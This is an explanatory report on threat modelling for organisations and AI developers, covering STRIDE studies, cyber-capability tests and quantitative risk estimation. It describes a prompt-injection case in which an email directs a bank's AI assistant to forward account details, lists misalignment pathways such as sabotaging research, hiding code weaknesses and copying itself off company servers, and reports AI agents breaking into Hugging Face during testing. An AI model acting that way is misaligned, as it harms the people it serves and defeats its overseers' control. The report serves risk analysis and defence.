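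For an organisation that uses STRIDE, missed threats are therefore a greater concern than incorrect ones. The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed, and working longer did not reliably help. The teams also varied widely. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

These were students, and experienced analysts might do better, but they had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had no more than two hours. The answer key came from the same checklists as the method, so the study can show how thoroughly the teams applied STRIDE, but not how many real threats lie outside it.

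Later experiments compared two variants of STRIDE to see which worked better. In the per-element variant, analysts look at each part of the diagram separately, and in the per-interaction variant they look at pairs of parts that exchange data. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested both variants with 110 students in teams. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students in smaller teams, mostly pairs, who analysed a home monitoring system.

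| Experiment | Variant | Correct threats per hour | Average share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Per element | 4.35 | 38% |
| 2018 | Per interaction | 3.27 | 42% |
| 2022 | Per element | 2.5 | 60% |
| 2022 | Per interaction | 3.57 | 57% |

Looking at single elements did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, but none of these differences between the variants is statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, and could not show that either. The gap between the two experiments is larger than most of the gaps between the variants. The later students had about two hours for the task and the earlier ones about four, so time and team size may matter more than which variant an organisation chooses. The 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in the share of threats that teams found, but the replication did not measure missed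 threats, which were the most important weakness in Leuven.

A little evidence comes from professionals. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that first identifies the most important assets and then follows scenarios through the diagram. The 15 participants worked at two automotive organisations, with one team per method at each. Teams using either method found threats at the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. With only two teams per method, the difference may have come from the people. Still, the result fits the bank's approach of deciding what to protect before listing threats.

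These experiments compare one threat modelling method with another, or with an answer key. None compares threat modelling with what an organisation would otherwise do, which is to ask some experienced people what worries them. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 students which suggested that people find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are written descriptions of how someone could abuse each function of a system. That experiment also had no group working without a method.

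The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the third year in Leuven, when four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. The researchers had explicitly asked for rules on how users should prove who they are, but before using STRIDE, every team assumed that the system would handle this. Afterwards the teams required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They had also had longer to think about the system by then, so the improvement may not be due to STRIDE alone. The researchers called for a proper experiment to test this.

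### Systems that contain an AI model

Threat modelling needs some changes when the system contains an AI model. An ordinary program treats what a stranger sends it as data, but a language model may follow instructions hidden in that data. If the bank had an AI assistant that summarised customers' emails, a criminal could send it an email telling it to forward account details. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what the organisation wants to protect, including intangibles such as users' trust, and covering accidents such as people relying on wrong answers. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, also starts with assets. It lists eight types, including training data, inputs and the model's parameters, and has defenders record which of these an attacker could read or change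 through each known flaw. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, defenders can check this record for flaws that make it possible, without analysing the whole product again.

Microsoft also advises ranking threats by severity alone, because a one-in-a-million failure can occur thousands of times a day in a popular product. But a company can account for the number of uses when it estimates likelihood, and still multiply likelihood by severity. These adaptations all concern attacks on an AI system. A developer that wants to know how its model could help criminals attack other people's systems has to model those systems too.

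### Threats that nobody thinks of

The main objection to threat modelling is that a threat model can include only the threats that its makers, or the people who wrote their checklists, have thought of. Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. The objection is stronger for new capabilities, because the checklists come from experience with older ones.

The studies suggest, however, that a lack of imagination is often not the problem. Every threat that the Leuven students missed was on a checklist they had been told to use, and the researchers thought the number of threats on it had overwhelmed the students. In New York, most of the missing defences were familiar ones.

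STRIDE also depends less on foresight than the objection assumes, because it starts from what could happen to a system rather than who might do it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face during a test, but a company that had asked how anyone could gain an administrator's powers over its servers would have been looking at the right weaknesses. Some defences, such as the bank's second approval, also work against attacks that nobody has described. Microsoft accepts that nobody can anticipate every misuse, so it recommends good logs, ways to detect trouble and frequent reviews.

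These replies do not cover harms that occur outside the system shown in the diagram. If criminals use AI to imitate a branch manager's voice and phone customers at home, they can steal money without accessing any of the bank's systems. A long checklist might make staff less likely to think of this, since they may feel they have finished once they reach the end. The STRIDE experiments cannot show whether that happens, because their answer keys came from the method's own list of threats.

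Escalation and deference don't solve this problem either. The five people on the bank's Monday call can't discuss a danger that none of them thinks of, and a famous researcher may never have considered a regional bank. A threat model at least produces a document that others can correct. Schneier suggests giving an attack tree to someone else to add what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary. At the bank, a branch employee who has taken a call from a worried customer could quickly add the fake voice.

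## Threat modelling for a new AI capability

The bank's staff began their threat model by drawing their own network. The developer in the running example has nothing comparable to draw, because its model finds flaws and writes exploits, and people could use it to attack almost any system. The developer could not work through the STRIDE checklists for every system at risk.

The developer can instead start from a harm and work back to the ability that would make it possible. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, follows this order. Meta names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works out threat scenarios, the ways each outcome could happen. It then asks which abilities a model would need to contribute to a scenario, and designs tests for them. Meta starts with outcomes because they change less than models do. For example, people feared an attack that would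 cripple thousands of companies at once long before any AI model could help with one.

### From the harm to the ability

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has published guidance on threat models for AI-enabled cyberattacks. It advises developers to look for the worst outcomes by studying past disasters such as the 2017 NotPetya attack, surveying specialists, or holding workshops for AI researchers and security staff.

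The outcome has to be specific enough to trace. "A serious cyberattack" is too vague, but the developer could write "Criminals use a flaw in one vendor's account software to steal $1 billion from several hundred small banks." The regional bank would be among the victims, but its own threat model would not show a loss on this scale because it covers only one bank.

Next come the actors. The Forum recommends writing down what each kind of attacker is assumed to have in skills, tools and money, from novices to state-backed groups. The developer then lists the stages of the attack, which security specialists call a kill chain, and asks which of them each actor can already manage. With invented entries, the result might look like this:

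| Stage | Novice | Criminal gang | State hacking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a new flaw in the vendor's software and write an exploit | No | No | Yes, in months |
| Get from there to the banks' payment systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stay unnoticed until the money has moved | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Launder the money | No | Yes | Yes |

The bottleneck is the step that most actors cannot now complete. For the gang, that step is finding the flaw. A model that finds it for them makes them far more dangerous, because they can already do most of the rest. The same help mainly saves the state service time. It gives the novice a working exploit, but he still does not know how to launder the money he steals. He becomes a serious threat only if the model can guide him through every stage or carry out the attack itself.

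Most of the Forum's members set their cyber thresholds for either a model that greatly helps people with little expertise or one that can run a whole attack without human help. The gang fits neither case well, although Amazon's threshold covers moderately skilled attackers. The Forum also concedes that the frameworks generally do not discuss how the most skilled and best-funded groups would use a model, though these groups may be able to do the most harm.

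The bottleneck is sometimes a mundane step. One of Meta's scenarios is large-scale fraud, including impersonation, so it would cover the fake calls from a branch manager that the bank's network diagram left out. One ability Meta lists for this scenario is moving money through chains of accounts without alerting banks, because manual work limits how much a scam centre can process. A developer that tested only how convincing its model's messages were would miss this ability. Meta has no test for nuclear weapons because it considers getting the materials the main obstacle, and a model's advice does not supply them.

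Once the developer knows the bottleneck, it can describe in testable terms the ability that would remove it. For the gang, this could be: "Given a large commercial program, the model finds a serious unreported flaw and writes a working exploit, without expert help, for less than £10,000." In Meta's version, the model makes it significantly cheaper or faster to find and exploit flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

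Small changes in such a description can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The Forum quotes an earlier version of Meta's framework, which described automated attacks on companies that followed best practice in security. The 2026 version refers to security typical for the kind of target. A model that can break into ageing bank systems but not into a well-run technology company would not meet the old description but could meet the new one. Meta also used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and now asks mainly whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Both changes bring more models under the framework, although the same revision relaxed what Meta must do about them.

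### Testing for the ability

Meta tests models for dangerous hacking abilities in two stages. It begins with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single machine with few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests.

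Allowing ten attempts makes this first stage very sensitive. A model that solves a challenge 13% of the time has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰). This sensitivity is useful in a first check, which should seldom miss a dangerous model, and repeated attempts are realistic because an attacker may be able to keep trying.

The harder tests follow the threat model more closely. Meta may ask the AI model to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, exploit a serious flaw in a large real program, or automate a step that its threat modelling has identified as a bottleneck. In one of Meta's examples, an attack on a realistic corporate network succeeds from start to finish without setting off an alert, which would confirm a "high" rating.

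The less directly a test measures the bottleneck, the more assessors have to guess. The Forum suggests linking threat models to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes ordinary programming errors. A good score may correlate with skill at finding security flaws, but assessors still need evidence that it does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out an entire attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 in May.

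Separate puzzles cannot show whether a model can use what it learns on one machine on the next, or recover after taking a wrong approach. As in the earlier example of a twenty-step attack, small gains in reliability at each step can also make a model much more likely to finish. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 3 attempts in 10 would get each step right about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would do so about 98.4% of the time. But ten attempts with each version are too few to be sure that the model improved. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, could appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons.

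Unlike many real networks, the simulated one had nobody monitoring it, no security tools to block or report an intruder, and no penalty for the model when it did things that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

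Even a fairly weak alarm system could make a large difference. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack. Only about 19% (0.95³²) of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded would still do so, and the success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%, or from 60% to about 12%. But in the developer's scenario, a gang that attacked 300 small banks with a 6% success rate would still get into about 18 of them.

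How much the missing defences matter depends on the victim. In the New York study, the city's Cyber Command had 1,331 machines that nobody monitored before the training. The institute's simulation was probably quite realistic for an attacker on one of those machines. The result is less informative for a bank with round-the-clock monitoring. Neither result would meet Meta's example of a "high" rating, because a test on a network without alarms cannot show whether a model evades them. But a developer with such results could hardly claim to have ruled out a high risk until it had repeated the attack with standard defences switched on.

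### What the safeguards leave

If the model has the dangerous ability, the developer asks what would still stop each actor from using it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, check customers' identities, limit how much each customer can use the model, and watch for signs of an attack. An identity check may deter a novice, but a money-laundering gang can probably buy an account in someone else's name, so the developer would rely more on monitoring to stop the gang.

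None of these measures protects a model that anyone can download, so Meta's assumptions about attackers depend on how it releases the model. If customers can reach the model only through Meta's own service, Meta assumes that attackers will try the best known tricks for getting round refusals. If Meta publishes the weights, it assumes that attackers can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

A developer also has to decide how well a safeguard must work. As an illustration, Meta gives a criterion for BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses typical tricks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that use these tricks. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of working, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least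 once about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A refusal rate like this slows an attacker down, but stops him only if the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes his account. Meta says it may demand more where the risk is greater, and it also requires evidence from other tests.

Developers can also use the threat model to find safeguards outside the AI model. In the developer's scenario, every theft passes through one vendor's software. If the vendor gets the model a few weeks before anyone else and repairs the flaws it finds, it protects several hundred banks at once. This is a better reason to give a company early access than its size or its good relations with the developer. Meta likewise considers early access for major software providers and security services when a model crosses its threshold.

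### Anthropic's claim that its threat models suffice

A developer that has blocked every path on its list still needs a reason to believe that the list is long enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly argues that its list is long enough for misalignment, which here means roughly that a model acts on aims or reasoning that its makers would find clearly objectionable. One of the eight claims supporting the report's conclusion is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

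*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the structure of the argument. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in computer code, or in training data, for later models to use. It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or run unnoticed on those inside. Finally, it could interfere with research at other AI developers, or with the decisions of major governments. Anthropic then divides the total risk as follows:

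Total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that someone created on purpose

The sufficiency claim is that the middle term is low. If it isn't, the conclusion fails no matter how well Anthropic has dealt with the eight pathways. Yet the claim takes up only about two of the report's 186 pages, and most of the other claims concern the first term.

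According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's evidence is essentially that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found only these pathways. For each one, Anthropic argues that the harm is unlikely or that it would notice and intervene in time. The post calls the argument unsatisfying. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) gives it slightly more support. It describes a pilot version of the exercise, in which Anthropic spent six months gathering information from hundreds of people and identified nine pathways. The list has not grown since then, which suggests that Anthropic's staff have few new ideas but does not show that no other pathways exist.

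The pilot described its nine pathways as "representative", a more modest claim than "sufficient". This suggests a better argument, that safeguards that work against a varied set of examples will probably work against similar dangers that nobody has listed. For example, monitoring what a model does could reveal many kinds of misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that Anthropic chose its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, so success against them is poor evidence of success against anything else. He considers the list useful and necessary, but insufficient for how heavily Anthropic relies on it.

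Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might hide their actions better, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they grow larger. Some forms of misalignment that appear only in particular circumstances might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four concern mistakes about the models, and none covers the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

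The claim also has a narrow scope. Anthropic said in its previous risk report, in February, that it was concentrating on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its main threat models do not include criminals who use a model to attack banks, even though in April Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz finds this odd but accepts that there is an argument for leaving out attacks that may not be catastrophic enough on their own. So even if the eight pathways suffice for misalignment, the bank cannot conclude that Anthropic has dealt with the dangers to banks.

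A catastrophe by a ninth pathway would refute the claim, but the developer needs to find out earlier. It could count near misses in which a model did something seriously wrong that none of the eight pathways describes. It could also ask a separate team to list pathways without seeing the original list. Suppose the team finds ten, including five of Anthropic's eight. If the team is equally likely to find any pathway, it has found about five-eighths of the total, so there are about 16. The two lists name 13 different pathways, which leaves about three unnamed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Real teams read the same papers and tend to have the same ideas, so the true number is probably higher. The method also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing pathways are.

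Outside reviewers can do some of this work if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither. Such a review can expose a gap in the reasoning, but finding a ninth pathway may require seeing how the company uses its models. METR had more information when it reviewed a different part of the February report, which rated the risk from automated research very low, because Anthropic also supplied unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

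### Harm during testing

Some of the incidents of 2026 arose during testing, a possibility that published threat models had covered only in part. Meta's April framework mentions a model that copies itself out of the company during an evaluation, or acquires computers or money to complete a task. It lists these under emerging risks, for which Meta does not yet have tests good enough to include. Anthropic's list also includes a model that copies itself elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on threat modelling concerns attackers who misuse a model, so a developer that followed it closely could overlook the risk from a test in which nobody meant any harm.

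Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's eight pathways. They concern harm that a model does on purpose, but he thinks most of the recent damage at OpenAI was incidental to something else the agents were trying to achieve. An agent that breaks into another company to help with its assigned task does not clearly fit any of the pathways.

Anthropic responded to the incidents by raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later document on its Claude 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, though, the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". Leaving a margin for error was sensible, but it also means that Anthropic did not rely fully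 on its own claim that the threat models were sufficient.

A developer knows how its testing environment is built, so it can diagram the environment and ask Shostack's four questions about it without having to predict the model's motives. The developer would mark every internet connection and every password the model could reach, and ask what would happen if the model treated a real company as part of the exercise.

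### Harms on nobody's list

Meta acknowledges that it may not have anticipated every scenario. It holds periodic workshops where its own and outside experts look for new outcomes and scenarios, and it designs new tests if they find any. It also considers whether a model with new abilities could bring new risks. A risk that the experts find must still meet four criteria before Meta adds it to the framework, including a path to harm that Meta can simulate. Meta uses its other safety processes for harms that develop slowly or that people can partly repair.

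Few other developers had promised even this much by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an audit published that December, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they oversee that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost all the companies lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks, and only Meta committed to scanning for novel ones after deployment.

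The scores depend on what the auditors chose to count, and they measure what companies promised in writing. A company may search for new risks without mentioning it, or promise a search and do little. Several companies have also replaced their frameworks since the audit. Meta's 2026 version keeps a form of its commitment. Meta will monitor how people use its models, take account of user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, and review the framework at least once a year. The framework does not specify how often the workshops must take place. OpenAI promises to reassess risks after a serious incident, but that is different from searching for new kinds of harm.

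The EU's Code of Practice calls for a broader search. A developer of one of the most capable models first lists the risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on what it knows about this model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of these risks and decides which are large enough to count as "systemic". The developer must also consider four specified risks, regardless of what the search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each identified risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

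Combining four named risks with an open search has an advantage over both a fixed list and strict entry criteria. The developer can't leave out one of the four because it is inconvenient, and the search can pick up threats to people's rights that wouldn't cause thousands of deaths. But the developer conducts the search itself and decides which findings to keep, and it has an incentive to keep fewer because each one adds work and may delay the release.

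Listing a harm does not ensure that anyone deals with it. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, writes about "orphan risks", which organisations neglect because they are hard to measure and do not fit existing ways of managing risk. At the regional bank, one such risk is that customers hear so much about fake calls that they stop believing real ones. The fraud team counts stolen money and the IT staff count intrusions, so nobody would record this loss of trust. The developer's model also creates an orphan risk. It could find so many real flaws in free software that the volunteers who maintain it cannot repair them all and might miss the worst ones. This risk would probably fail the entry criteria of most frameworks because it involves no attacker and no single catastrophic event. If the developer thinks the problem matters, it has to make a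 named person responsible for it.

For some dangers, a developer does not need a complete list of the ways harm could occur, because many of them require the same few controls to fail. Meta takes this approach to loss of control. It cannot foresee every harm an uncontrolled model might do, so it asks what would make two essential controls fail: its ability to judge a model's safety before release, and its ability to monitor the model in use. The bank's second approval of large payments is similar. Neither helps with harms that bypass the controls, such as the loss of trust in phone calls.

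A monitor that checks only for listed kinds of misbehaviour will miss any others. Mowshowitz suggests that monitors should also flag unexplained activity and check a random sample of activity that looks harmless. The developer could have someone read twenty unflagged sessions a week. This would hardly ever catch a one-in-a-million event. But if the model did something strange in one session out of fifty, the reader would have about a one in three chance of seeing it in the first week and would probably see it within a month.

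## Estimating the size of the risk

In their threat model, the regional bank's staff roughly estimated the yearly chance of a theft at 7.4% once criminals have the new AI model. If a theft would cost the bank £2 million (another invented figure), the expected loss is £148,000 a year, compared with £58,000 without the AI model. Requiring a second approval for large payments would cut the £148,000 to £38,000. These figures are averages over many such years, and in most of them the bank would lose nothing.

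The developer has a harder problem, because many criminal groups could use its model against hundreds of banks. Its threat model shows which step the gang cannot complete, but not how many thefts would follow if the AI model completed it. Safety frameworks rarely make this clear either. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no tests that rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Two assessors could agree that a model gives criminals significant help while one expects $10 million in extra losses and the other $10 billion.

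### Six steps from a scenario to a number

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their co-authors published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), which sets out a method for producing numerical estimates of AI risk. Most of the method's parts come from older industries such as nuclear power and finance.

The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories used for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, and they keep the realistic ones that have been common in the past and in which AI is likely to help.

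The researchers then describe each scenario with four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They break the chance of success down into the steps of the attack, and experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed, assuming the previous one worked. Smaller steps make it easier to see where AI helps. But a list of specific steps can leave out routes that an expert's overall judgement would have allowed for, and each expert may picture a different attack. The researchers therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it.

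The third step sets the baseline, the value of each factor when attackers have no useful AI. It comes from incident reports, past rates and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. To test one reviewer, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test was tiny, but he was evidently reading the figures critically.

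Fourth, the researchers choose indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. They mostly use benchmarks because these are cheap and can be run on every new model. An experiment comparing people working with and without AI would give better evidence, but would cost far more and cover only the models tested.

In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. They take a benchmark task, suppose it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate each factor for criminals who have that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to each factor. When a new model comes out, the developer can use its score to look up the estimates without calling the experts together again.

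The last step is to combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely losses of different sizes are.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the developer applies the method to criminals who rob small banks through flaws in one vendor's software. All the figures are invented.

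| Factor | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Attempts that succeed | 2% | 4% |
| Loss from each success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss each year | $8 million | $48 million |

The expected loss is the product of the four factors. It rises sixfold because the success rate doubles and the number of attempts triples, from 200 to 600 a year.

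The developer is unsure of all four figures. If the true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, the yearly loss could be anywhere from $24 million to $72 million. Varying one factor at a time shows which one matters most:

| Factor | Range | Expected loss each year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 to 70 | $40 million to $56 million |
| Attempts per group | 8 to 12 | $38 million to $58 million |
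| Attempts that succeed | 2% to 6% | $24 million to $72 million |
| Loss from each success | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $36 million to $60 million |

The success rate is the factor to study next because it causes the widest spread in the estimate. It could also change some decisions that no other factor could change on its own. For example, if the developer would restrict the model whenever the expected loss exceeded $30 million, only the success rate could bring the estimate below that limit without a change in another factor in the table. The developer could therefore repeat its attack tests on a network with working alarms before spending anything on counting criminal groups.

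In a simulation that varies all four factors at once, with every value in each range equally likely, about 90% of results fall between $24 million and $80 million. The extremes of $12 million and $126 million occur only if all four factors are at their lowest or highest together.

### The Delphi procedure

The developer could get its success rates from a Delphi panel, a procedure that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for high and low values. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity prevents the experts from giving an argument more weight because a famous panellist made it.

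Suppose five experts first put the success rate at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The expert who answered 20% explains that she assumed the gang had already bought an employee's password. The others had not assumed this, so the facilitator rewrites the question to rule it out. Another expert points out that an exploit that works at one bank will probably work at others with the same software. In the second round, the answers are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Much of the original disagreement was about what the question meant, and averaging the first answers would have hidden this.

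The experts may also have converged simply because they saw the group's view, and Cooke's work on panels showed that agreement is not a sign of accuracy. The procedure is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites three to four months as typical for three rounds. A study of five American nuclear power plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

Murray and his co-authors use a shorter variant with the same format as Burgman's workshops, an open discussion between two private rounds of estimates.

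### The cyber study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from fake emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers invited 43 security experts to join the panel, and nine accepted.

The nine experts worked on only one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small business, steals its files, locks them and demands a ransom. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, even this one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, and making them takes weeks or months of part-time work.

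The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. If the developer's experts disagreed as widely about the number of attempts per group, say from 5 to 20, the loss in the worked example would range from $24 million to $96 million, and it would be better to study attempts next instead. Some answers were careless. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for all five levels.

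For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario has both human and language model estimates. On that scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three factors are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

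In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. They rose further if the AI could solve every task on the two benchmarks used. With the October 2025 AI, the largest increase was in amateur email fraud. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. AI seemed to make attacks more numerous in some scenarios and more successful or more damaging in others.

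The estimated risk fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the shape of those ranges, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI makes large companies safer from ransomware.

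All the estimates assume that attackers can use an AI model without safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think comparisons can help, for example in choosing which defences to fund first. Even these comparisons depend mostly on one language model's judgement, with a single human check. The best AI in the study also predates Claude Mythos Preview by half a year.

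### Language models in place of the panel

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in a Delphi study with language models. Five simulated experts with different backgrounds give estimates and reasons, and another model acts as the facilitator. This takes far less time and money than a human panel, so an organisation can repeat the study whenever the evidence changes.

Nobody knows the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so the researchers first tested the panels on something they could check. They took published results from three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate and asked the panels to estimate it from the other systems' success rates. Estimates from the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated strongly with the hidden results (0.91 to 0.98). They were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of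 the other systems' success rates. When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on two of the three benchmarks.

The panels evidently used what they knew about the AI systems, but predicting one system's test score from similar systems' scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. The panels were also overconfident, as the ranges their members called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark and model.

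The researchers then compared simulated panels with human ones. For the ransomware scenario in the cyber study, the simulated experts came close to the human medians on probabilities but again differed on quantities. Claude Opus 4.1 gave larger increases than the humans when the hypothetical AI was very capable, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower figures in the original study. Users therefore cannot correct for the error by always raising or always lowering a language model's answers. In a study of rising sea levels, both simulated panels gave estimates of about 65 mm for the rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, compared with the human experts' median of 120 mm.

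One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from a misunderstanding. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers to get $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. The researchers found the error by reading the simulated experts' written reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Being able to question a panel again the same afternoon is an advantage of using simulated experts. However, the researchers knew where to look because they had human answers for comparison, which an organisation relying entirely on simulated experts would lack.

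Five simulated experts are also less diverse than they appear. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. An organisation that wants a second opinion should therefore ask a different language model or, preferably, a person.

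### Updating the estimate

The developer's estimate should change when a new test result arrives. A Bayesian network can update it. The network is a diagram that links the uncertain quantities and records how likely each value is, given the values of the quantities that affect it. When someone enters a new fact, the network recalculates the other probabilities. Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks for AI risk because they can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion.

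In the worked example, suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that its model can get through a network with working alarms. If it can, 6% of attacks succeed, and if it cannot, 2% do, which gives the average of 4%. The developer now runs a test that a capable model would pass 80% of the time and a less capable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 89%:

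(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If the model passes the test, the expected success rate rises to about 5.6%, and the yearly loss rises from $48 million to about $67 million. If the model fails, the loss drops to about $33 million. It stays above the $24 million that corresponds to a 2% success rate because a capable model would fail the test one time in five.

The networks in the cyber study recalculate the risk when someone enters a new benchmark score, but they cannot use the success of one step to estimate how likely another is to succeed.

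### Too few past cases

Critics can object that there is little data for such a calculation. Attackers publish little about their work, and what they do reveal is mostly about successful attacks. Companies often don't disclose attacks on them. The baseline is therefore based on incomplete records, which may already be a year or two old.

A completely new kind of attack has no baseline. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant's control systems, multiplying the number of past attempts by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks, although experts had told them that AI agents might become attackers themselves. They considered the choice reasonable for the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that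 had looked only at the nine scenarios would not have considered such attacks, though one break-in does not show that they will cause much of the total damage.

### Factors that move together

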